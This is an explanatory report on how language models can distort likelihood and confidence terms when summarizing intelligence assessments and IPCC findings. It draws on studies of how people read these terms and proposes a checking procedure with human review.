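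The rules for using AI in intelligence analysis are still incomplete. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was developing a policy framework and standards for AI. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, argues that a recent intelligence community directive on AI only partly connects the technology with tradecraft standards, and that agencies should build those standards into their tools. Ellis has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* lists as an open question what confidence level should accompany such insights.

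Less is publicly known about AI drafting in the intelligence agencies of America's allies. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, but does not say whether MI6 used it to draft judgements. Canadian agencies do not seem to have published an account of AI drafting.

For Australia, the best public evidence is SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that included workshops in Canberra and Washington. It found that managers in Australia and the United States had banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to narrow tasks such as summarizing documents, which it said the models of the time could easily do. But models also drop hedges and broaden conclusions when they summarize, so restricting them to summaries does not prevent these errors.

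### What ICD 203 asks of a drafter

ICD 203 sets out four duties for expressing uncertainty about a major judgement. Software can check part of each one from the text.

| Duty | What software can check from the text | What the text can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| State the likelihood | Whether the term is in the table and follows the rules for its use | Whether the probability is right |
| State confidence in the basis | Whether the draft states its confidence, and whether that fits its own description of the sources | Whether that description is accurate |
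| Explain the causes of uncertainty | Whether the draft gives a specific cause and its effect on the judgement | Which causes the draft leaves out |
| Say what would change the judgement | Whether the draft names an observable event | How much the event would change the probability |

The likelihood rules are the easiest to automate. A program can look for undefined terms, terms from both sets, and sentences that combine a likelihood with a confidence level. For example, it would catch "highly likely", which sounds official but mixes "highly probable" with "very likely" and belongs to neither set. It would need to take context into account so that it doesn't treat "a remote province" as a probability of 1 to 5%.

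Software can also find contradictions. If a draft calls two outcomes "likely" (at least 55% each) and only one of them can happen, their probabilities add up to at least 110%. But these checks won't catch a draft that says "likely" where the evidence supports only a "roughly even chance".

ODNI allows confidence labels such as "high confidence" but does not require them. A model could notice that a draft states high confidence in a judgment but describes its only source as untested. But if the draft wrongly describes the source as reliable, the model needs the original reporting to find the mistake.

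ICD 203 is also difficult to apply to a report without a human author, because it requires a statement of the analyst's confidence, which depends partly on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Either an analyst has to adopt the machine's judgement, or the agency has to define what confidence means for a machine. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, points out that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon proposes an amendment under which analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Under that rule, an analyst would still have to answer for a fully autonomous assessment.

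The causes of uncertainty can include the age or amount of the information, gaps in it and the nature of the issue. The draft must also explain how they affect the judgement. "Our information is incomplete" mentions a gap but doesn't explain its effect. "We have had no reporting from inside the ruling party since March, and we assume that its leaders have not changed their minds" shows the reader where the judgement could fail. A model can probably tell the two sentences apart. But a drafting model could invent the gap in the second sentence, and a checker that saw only the text would have no reason to flag it.

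There is some evidence that models can grade such explanations. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people and a model used a scale of 1 to 5 to score the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events on several criteria, including how well it dealt with uncertainties and counterarguments. More than 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the model's. This is a lenient test, though, because GPT-5's reasoning averaged 3.94 for uncertainty, and a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of every human rating of 3, 4 or 5.

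The last duty is to name indicators, events that would make the judgement more or less certain. A good indicator has to be more probable in one outcome than in the other. Suppose the coalition has a 70% chance of collapsing before June, and a minister's resignation is three times as probable if the coalition is going to collapse as if it will survive. After a resignation, the probability of collapse is

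(0.7 × 3) / (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.875

and the correct term changes from "likely" to "very likely". If passing a budget is three times as probable for a coalition that will survive, it lowers the chance of collapse to about 44%, which is "unlikely". Public quarrels that are equally common in both cases change nothing, although they would look perfectly sensible in a list of indicators. To tell these events apart, the checker has to know the country's politics. A capable model may know a lot about them, but it is then making a new judgement and no longer just checking the text.

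The AI coworkers Ellis describes would both draft judgements and check drafts, but it is not public whether the same model would do both. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an unsupported likelihood term. If the checker catches 80% of these, 2% of all drafts still contain one after review. If it tends to miss the same errors as the drafter and catches only 40%, the figure is 6%. SCSP suggests that AI could make the review process, which involves a lot of repeated human work, more efficient. Some of that repetition may be worth keeping, because a second person is more likely to make different mistakes.

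### The Air Force's open question

In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research topic published by the US Air Force's Air University, the intelligence staff of the 55th Wing asks how to verify that language models comply with ICD 203 when they summarize intelligence. The topic names objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources, but does not mention the rules on uncertainty. A summary could therefore meet all three named standards and still replace "likely" with "will".

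The staff thinks models' ability to summarize everything the agencies know about a topic is too powerful to ignore. But the staff also points out that models may invent sources and give different answers to the same input, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

Nobody seems to have published a complete account of how language models handle likelihood and confidence scales when drafting intelligence analysis. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapts a form that the Department of Homeland Security used to evaluate human analysis. The scorecard rates an AI system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards. In the paper's example, a fictitious system earns credit for stating how many reports a summary came from and linking to them. Such a scorecard helps an agency choose a system, but a good overall rating doesn't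 show that a particular summary kept the likelihood terms in its source reports.

McMahon gives more specific requirements for two of the nine standards, those on separating information from judgement and on considering alternatives. An AI tool should cite its sources, mark exact quotations and separate facts from descriptions of them. In one example, a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarizes this as driving "evasively" has added a judgement about the suspect's intentions. The tool may add that the suspect might have been trying to avoid surveillance, but only in a separate statement with a source for that interpretation.

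IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, created the *REASON* program to develop software that helps analysts as they write. Like a grammar checker, it would comment on a draft, suggesting evidence the analyst has missed and pointing out weak arguments. IARPA did not design it to write complete reports, so the analyst would still choose the likelihood term.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 review, sets a standard close to what the Air Force wants. Every claim must be traceable, confidence levels must be calibrated, disagreements between sources must be visible, and an analyst must review the product. None of the papers it covers shows a language model system fully meeting this standard. In one of these papers, models could produce structured drafts early in an investigation, but none wrote acceptable reports on complex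 questions such as who was behind a cyberattack.

An agency could test part of the Air Force's question itself. It could give a model invented reports with known scale terms and count how often the summaries keep each term with its claim. To test political independence, it could swap the names of two parties in a report and see whether the likelihood term changes. It would have to run each case many times because the same input can produce different summaries. Even 100 faithful summaries in a row would not rule out a failure rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

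### Inconsistent confidence levels

Checking confidence levels is harder still, because the agencies have not agreed on what the levels mean. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI (2024) released after a freedom of information request, traces much of the disagreement to the 2007 version of ICD 203, which required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they used different criteria. All of them gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception.

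Policymakers found the results confusing, especially when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. In 2013, a senior official, Robert Cardillo, ordered the National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's joint estimates, to put the two in separate statements. The 2015 directive extended the rule to all agencies, but the confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The paper also suggests that analysts default to "moderate" in most products.

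A model trained on such reports would learn all these practices at once. Suppose two good sources support a judgement about a government known for deception. One agency looks mainly at the sources and writes "high confidence", while another also considers the deception and writes "low confidence". If 60% of the training examples for such cases come from the first agency and nothing identifies which agency wrote them, the model does best by predicting "high" 60% of the time and "low" 40%. A user who sets the temperature to zero would always get "high". Either way, the model isn't applying the second agency's criteria, even if an analyst there is using it.

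The default to "moderate" could also teach the model to choose that label regardless of the evidence, as the smallest model tested on US climate findings probably did with "high".

Older reports would add to the confusion. In the 1950s and 1960s, "confidence" often meant the margin of error around an estimated number, such as Soviet production. In 1984, an intelligence committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched expressions of likelihood with probability ranges. A model trained on the whole archive would learn from texts that use "confidence" to mean a margin of error, a probability or a rating of the sources.

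Putting example reports in the prompt instead of training on them has the same weakness. Search software will probably select examples by subject, so an analyst who asks about one country may get reports from three agencies with three sets of criteria. Labeling each example with its agency would help, but the agency's own definition may still be vague. A better first step would be to have several analysts rate the same set of past judgements under written criteria. If they often disagree, the labels are not yet good enough to train or test a model.

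The paper's example shows how hard the criteria are to write. The paper calls it plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. A checker could flag the second combination, but that combination is sometimes reasonable. A country that has not had a coup in a century will almost certainly not have one tomorrow, even if an agency has no sources there. An agency that rates only its sources would have low confidence in that judgement, while one that also considers the logic of the argument could have high confidence.

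The university researchers offered four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept more rigorously, replace it, or do nothing. Their information ends in April 2019, and practice may have improved since. But ICD 203 still has no table of confidence levels, so developers won't find the official definition there to put in a prompt.

### Seven terms or four

Analysts may seldom apply the likelihood scale's official definitions. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without thinking of percentages. Much of their best work was in emails and phone calls, where a seven-point scale was impractical. The former analyst also sat through debates over "likely" versus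 "very likely" and thinks "likely" would have been enough for the reader.

The proposed remedy is a scale with four broader ranges. The argument is that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points, so analysts would use a coarser scale more often and make more accurate judgments with it.

This description of the present scale is partly wrong. The scale's boundaries fall on multiples of five, but its ranges are 10 to 25 points wide, except for those of the two extreme terms. Broader ranges will contain the right probability more often, but they give the reader less information. The proposal would also define "possible" as 30 to 50%, although people and models disagree about the meaning of this word more than almost any other.

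However, the former analyst has a point about precision, because using seven terms instead of four does little for average accuracy. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a forecaster replaces each one with the middle of its range. For a range of width w, this adds an average of w²/12 to the Brier score. The average increase is about 0.0033 across ICD 203's seven ranges, with the outer two extended to 0 and 100%, and about 0.0052 with four equal ranges. The difference is tiny next to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

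They matter more for decisions about rare disasters. Suppose failing to evacuate an embassy before an attack is ten times as bad as evacuating it. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10%. That means evacuating at 22%, which ICD 203 calls "unlikely", but not at 3%, which it calls "remote". The four-part scale seems to put everything below 30% in one category, so the ambassador would get the same word in both cases.

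The better argument for ICD 203's likelihood scale is that all the agencies share it, however many terms it has. If one agency calls an attack "likely" and another calls it "very likely", a reader with the table knows that their estimates differ, unless both are exactly 80%. Without common ranges, both agencies might mean the same probability. The directive requires agencies to point out significant disagreements to readers, which is difficult if nobody can tell whether the agencies disagree.

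Shared ranges also make it possible to score judgements. ICD 203 notes that clear meaning lets someone assess accuracy once the necessary information is available. If each analyst meant something different by "likely", the share of "likely" judgements that came true would be a poor measure of their accuracy. Four shared ranges would preserve this advantage, so the case for a simpler scale is reasonable, provided that every agency changes at the same time.

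AI assistants could make the scale easier to use, but they could also make it look more widely used than it is. Suppose an analyst writes "likely" in an email, in its ordinary sense, and an assistant preparing the formal report adds "(55–80%)". The report then contains an estimate that the analyst never made. An assistant should ask for the analyst's probability before adding a range. It should be just as careful with old reports, since many of the analysts who wrote them may not have had the scale in mind.

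### Text that sounds authoritative

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments "sound authoritative" and that analysts may give them too much weight. Models can produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and an analyst with a heavy workload may accept one uncritically. A likelihood scale can't solve this problem. Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, also worries that models will push analysts toward mainstream interpretations, and that junior analysts will learn less if they have fewer discussions with their mentors.

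This warning is plausible, but the article reports no experiment with analysts. McMahon cites studies in which AI improved some knowledge workers' performance, while others relied on it too much and let its output replace their own judgement. Time pressure could make this overreliance worse. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms rewarding speed and readability make it harder for analysts to hold back when they don't know enough.

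Official terms could make a draft seem better supported than it is. "We assess that the coalition will likely collapse before June. We have moderate confidence in this judgement" reads like the work of a team that has weighed its sources, but a model can write it without any. If a checking program then reports that the draft complies with ICD 203, a busy reviewer may take this as approval of the judgement, though the program checked only the wording. The report would be less misleading if it listed the rules checked and stated that nobody has yet compared the likelihood with the evidence.

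Pfaff recommends that analysts separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used. Pfaff also recommends that agencies use several models, train analysts to question the output, and keep audit logs so that they can investigate judgements that go wrong. McMahon argues that analysts can't always disclose AI use in practice, because they may not know where AI has already processed the information they receive.

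A narrower record of likelihood terms would be easier to keep. The drafting software could log who or what first chose each term, whether anyone changed it and which sources were open at the time. An agency could then compare how often events described as "likely" happened when an analyst chose the term and when a model did. It could also see how often analysts change a model's suggestions. If they almost never do, either the model is very good or they have stopped checking, and the outcomes would help the agency tell which.

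## One policy briefing traced from source to reader

Several of these errors can occur in the same text. Suppose an American embassy asks a language model for a short climate-security briefing based on one real IPCC finding and one invented intelligence judgement. The rewrites below are also invented, but each edit resembles ones researchers have recorded.

The IPCC finding, from its 2007 report, is that the temperatures of the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days were "likely to have increased due to anthropogenic forcing" (human influence on the climate). A real briefing would cite a newer report, but this example uses the 2007 sentence because *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how people understand it.

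The intelligence judgement follows ICD 203: "Violent protests over power cuts are likely in the capital before October. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because it rests on two sources."

### From two sources to one headline

The model first paraphrases each source, then merges them into one sentence and finally shortens the result to a headline.

| Stage | Text | Changes |
|---|---|---|
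| Paraphrase of the IPCC finding | Human influence has probably made extremely hot nights hotter. | Blurring: "probably" is not in the IPCC's table. Narrower scope: the cold nights and cold days are gone. |
| Paraphrase of the judgement | Violent protests over power cuts are very likely in the capital before October. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. | Inflation: "likely" has become "very likely". The reason for the moderate confidence is gone. |
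| Merging | We have moderate confidence that climate change, by making nights hotter, will set off violent protests in the capital before October. | Blurring: both likelihood terms are gone, and the confidence level now applies to the protests themselves. Changed scope: climate change has become the cause. |
| Shortening | Climate change will bring hotter nights and unrest. | Inflation: both outcomes now sound certain. Wider scope: the city and the date are gone, and a finding about past warming has become a forecast. |

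Narrowing the IPCC finding to hot nights does little harm. If human influence has warmed all three extremes, it has warmed hot nights, so the narrower claim is at least as probable as the original.

Merging is the most serious error, because it creates a claim that neither source makes. Suppose there is an 83% chance that human influence has made hot nights hotter and a 67.5% chance of protests. If the two are independent, there is a 56% chance that both are true. If, given both, there is a 50% chance that the heat would be the cause of the protests, the merged claim has a probability of 28%. That is "unlikely" on both scales, but the sentence reads like a forecast with decent support.

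### Two meanings of "likely" on one page

Even if the model makes none of these mistakes and copies both sources exactly, the briefing will contain "likely" twice. A reader who knows ICD 203 will probably read both as 55 to 80%, although the IPCC defines the word as 66 to 100%.

This reader takes the IPCC finding to mean a probability between 55% and 80%. The midpoint of the range falls from 83% to 67.5%, which is deflation even though the wording is unchanged.

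The error could be larger than the midpoints suggest. Budescu and colleagues gave this finding a range of 80 to 90% as an illustration of how the IPCC could print narrower ranges. If the IPCC did have that range in mind, the correct ICD 203 term would be "very likely", and the reader's range would meet the IPCC's only at 80%.

ICD 203 has no rule for terms quoted from another institution's scale. But ODNI requires that readers receive the message the analyst intended, which is a good reason to name the scale a term comes from.

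### What one extra word can cost

The embassy has to decide whether to move the families of its staff out of the capital before the protests. A simple rule is to act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent:

act if p > C / L

Suppose moving the families costs $3 million and would prevent a loss of $4 million if protests break out. The threshold is 3/4, or 75%.

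| Term | Midpoint in ICD 203 | Expected loss without moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 67.5% | $2.7 million | Stay |
| Very likely | 87.5% | $3.5 million | Move |

The analysts wrote "likely", so the families should stay, but the paraphrase used a stronger word, and under the same rule the embassy should move them. If the true probability is 67.5%, the embassy spends $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.7 million, so the stronger word costs it $300,000 on average.

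The midpoints are a simplification. "Likely" also covers 78%, and at that probability moving the families would be the right decision, so the inflated briefing would lead to a better decision by accident. An embassy facing a decision this close should ask the analysts for a narrower range.

Changing "likely" to "very likely" reverses a decision only if the probability needed to act lies between 67.5% and 87.5%. If these thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the change would reverse one decision in five. The headline is worse, because a reader who takes "will bring unrest" literally would act at almost any threshold.

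### How many of 20 judgements would change

A longer briefing might contain 20 judgements. At the 15 to 25% rates that Belem and colleagues measured for academic abstracts, a single rewrite would alter 3 to 5 of these judgements and make 2 to 5 sound more certain than their sources.

This estimate assumes that the measured rates are accurate and apply to briefings as well as academic abstracts, and that the model rewrites the text only once and keeps all 20 judgements. The rates for X-ray reports would give at most one altered judgement, and the rates Du and colleagues measured for findings with a certainty cue would give 11 to 13. None of these figures includes changes of scope or confusion between scales.

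At 15%, the lowest rate for abstracts, the chance that at least one of the 20 judgements changes is 96% if the changes are independent (1 − 0.85²⁰). Most of these changes would not affect a decision. Even if each one moved a judgement by a full ICD 203 term and a separate decision depended on each judgement, at most about one decision per briefing would be reversed, assuming the decision thresholds are evenly spread.

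### How people read the IPCC's terms

Even when readers see a perfect copy of the source, they may not understand the terms as the institution defines them. Budescu and colleagues showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from the 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

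One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The table below gives the median best estimates.

| Term | IPCC range | No numbers in the text | Numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
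| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, readers assigned "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability. A government that reads "very unlikely" as a one-in-three chance might spend heavily on a risk that the IPCC puts below one in ten.

Printing the ranges reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The true improvement may be smaller, because the paper also reports that in the two groups that saw ranges, 53% and 55% of the estimates were consistent, which would leave about 46% outside. The clickable table helped less than the printed ranges.

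Inflation can change the decision even if the reader doesn't know any official scale. If a model changes the IPCC's "likely" to "very likely", the median reader's estimate rises from 67% to 86%, which crosses the embassy's threshold of 75%.

People tend to read the terms as closer to 50% than intended, while most models make claims sound more certain. The two errors can cancel out for a particular claim, but not reliably. If the intended probability is 70%, a typical reader of "likely" will estimate 3 points too low, while a typical reader of the inflated version will estimate 16 points too high.

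*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples and 17 languages. Every sample showed the same pull toward 50%. Printing the ranges beside the terms again brought readers closer to the IPCC's definitions, and it also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages.

However, Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only about 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, even when they could see the numbers. Budescu told them that some people may be unable to suppress their own beliefs about the climate. Wintle and colleagues found a much higher share, 82%, for ICD 203 terms with printed ranges. The difference may be partly because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrow and close to the ends of the scale.

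Budescu recommends changing the ranges to fit ordinary usage. Researchers derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of the estimates were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Only the IPCC can change its ranges, but anyone who prepares a briefing can print the existing ones.

### How IPCC authors read their own terms

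Experts match the official ranges better than the public does, but not as well as one might expect. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed authors from the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle in 2018. The IPCC authors gave a probability interval for "likely" and for "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. The table shows how often the whole interval fell inside the official range.

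| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

This test is strict enough that an author who answered "60 to 80%" for "likely" would fail, although most of that interval is correct. On a similar test by Budescu and colleagues, 8% of volunteers without guidance passed for "likely" and 5% for "very unlikely".

IPCC authors gave wider intervals when confidence was medium, and their bounds moved toward 50%. The official range for "likely" is the same at every confidence level, so many authors seem to have let the confidence level change the probability. If they combine the two labels this way, a policymaker who reads one briefing probably will too. Printing the range would help even expert readers, although Kause and colleagues did not test this.

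### How people respond to confident AI text

Readers can't easily tell from an AI text whether its confidence is justified. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct, using only the question and the model's explanation. The chance that a person rated a right answer above a wrong one was about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. The same measure was about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

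People trusted answers that began with "I am sure" more than answers that began with "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A fluent page of background could therefore make a weak judgement in a briefing more convincing.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, simulating a system where the two always match. People's trust became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The study used old models, such as GPT-3.5, and participants who knew little about the subjects.

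A more recent experiment suggests that dropping a hedge persuades readers more than adding emphasis does. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. Hedged responses moved people an average of 10.6 points toward the AI's position, and responses with phrases such as "undoubtedly" moved them 13.2 points. Neutral responses, with neither hedges nor emphasis, moved them most, by 15.6 points.

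The neutral version resembles a briefing sentence from which a model has deleted "likely". The sentence doesn't look exaggerated, so readers have no obvious reason to distrust it. In the factual half of the experiment, however, the AI was always right, so the larger shift there was toward the truth.

The evidence is less clear on whether hedges help people reject wrong answers. A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm not sure, but..."*, tested hedges in AI answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy, while Wu and colleagues write that first-person hedges reduced overreliance on incorrect answers. These hedges expressed the AI's own doubt, whereas "likely" in a briefing comes from an institution and has a defined range, so readers may respond to it differently.

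### A checking procedure

The embassy could prevent most of the errors in the constructed briefing with five steps:

1. Extract each likelihood term and confidence level together with its claim, including the place, period and any scenario. Record which institution issued it.
2. Carry the terms and the claim over unchanged. The model may write the text around them, but it may not merge two claims.
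3. Print the range and the institution beside each likelihood term, as in "likely (IPCC: 66–100%)".
4. Compare the finished draft with the sources claim by claim.
5. Send every change to a person, who decides whether to keep it.

The briefing would then contain the IPCC's finding with "likely (IPCC: 66–100%)" and the protest judgement with "likely (ICD 203: 55–80%)", followed by the sentence about moderate confidence. It would not present climate change as the cause of the protests, because neither source does. An analyst who believes there is a link can add it as a separate judgement with its own likelihood term.

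Some IPCC sentences need an extra edit because they state likelihood and confidence together. Kause and colleagues quote the finding that a collapse of a major Atlantic Ocean current this century is "very unlikely" in the scenarios considered, with high confidence. To comply with ICD 203, an American briefing should give the likelihood first, as "very unlikely (IPCC: 0–10%)", and state the IPCC's high confidence in a separate sentence. A person should approve the split because it changes the source's wording.

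### Which steps researchers have tested

Printing the range is the step with the best evidence. It improved people's understanding in all three experiments that tested it. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding the institution's name prevents confusion between two scales. A simple experiment could give people who know ICD 203 a briefing with both kinds of "likely" and ask them for the probability of each claim.

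The evidence on extraction is only indirect. Du and colleagues' automatic search was 82% accurate, and at that rate the embassy would get 3 or 4 of its 20 judgements wrong at the first step. Official terms should be easier to find because the list of them is short, but a person should still check the extracted claims before the model starts writing.

Copying preserves the words by design, but the surrounding text may still affect how readers understand them.

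Parts of the comparison have worked in trials, though nobody seems to have tested all five steps together. GPT-5.4 mini recognized most deliberate changes in certainty, and a checklist helped one of Kaliutau's models detect changes of scope. For whole documents, Belem and colleagues tested their judge on 160 medical texts and rewrites with known changes, and its verdicts were generally in the right direction.

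The last step depends on a person actually checking. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often wrong, and they felt more confident. When rewarded for accuracy, people asked for less advice and overrode it more often. The embassy could therefore make a named person responsible for each change and show that person the source and the draft before the checking model's verdict.

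The workload should be manageable. Suppose the model alters 4 of the 20 judgements despite its instructions, and the checker catches 90% of these changes but also flags 13% of the unchanged judgements. The person would then review about six cases (on average, 3.6 real changes and 2.1 false alarms), which would take about half an hour at five minutes each. Subtle changes will be harder to catch than the deliberate ones in the trials, so if a briefing could lead to an evacuation, the person should compare all 20 judgements with the source by hand.

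### Would this make briefings unreadable?

One objection is that people ask for a briefing to avoid reading the sources, and that fixed phrases and brackets would make it tedious. Twenty ranges in a row might also look like a statistical table, and some readers would start skipping them.

A note such as "(IPCC: 66–100%)" adds only two or three words, though, so notes for 20 judgements add 40 to 60 words, or about 5% of a 1,000-word briefing. The procedure also lets the model rewrite the background and explanations and reorder the text, which are the changes that can improve readability most.

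A table at the top or a link would look tidier, but readers used the official ranges less when they were presented that way. The embassy could save space by naming the institution once per section, as long as all the terms there come from the same scale.

If the briefing is still too long, the embassy should cut whole judgements instead of their qualifiers. A reader with five complete judgements knows less than one with 20, but can act on those five. The threshold rule needs a probability, so a reader can't apply it to judgements without likelihood terms.

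The objection is stronger for readers who have no decision to make and only want a general picture. For them, "likely" without a range may be enough, as long as the full version is one click away. Researchers have measured how well people understand printed ranges, but the experiments described here don't show whether ranges slow readers down or make them stop reading. An embassy could find out by giving each version to half of its readers and asking them a few questions afterwards.
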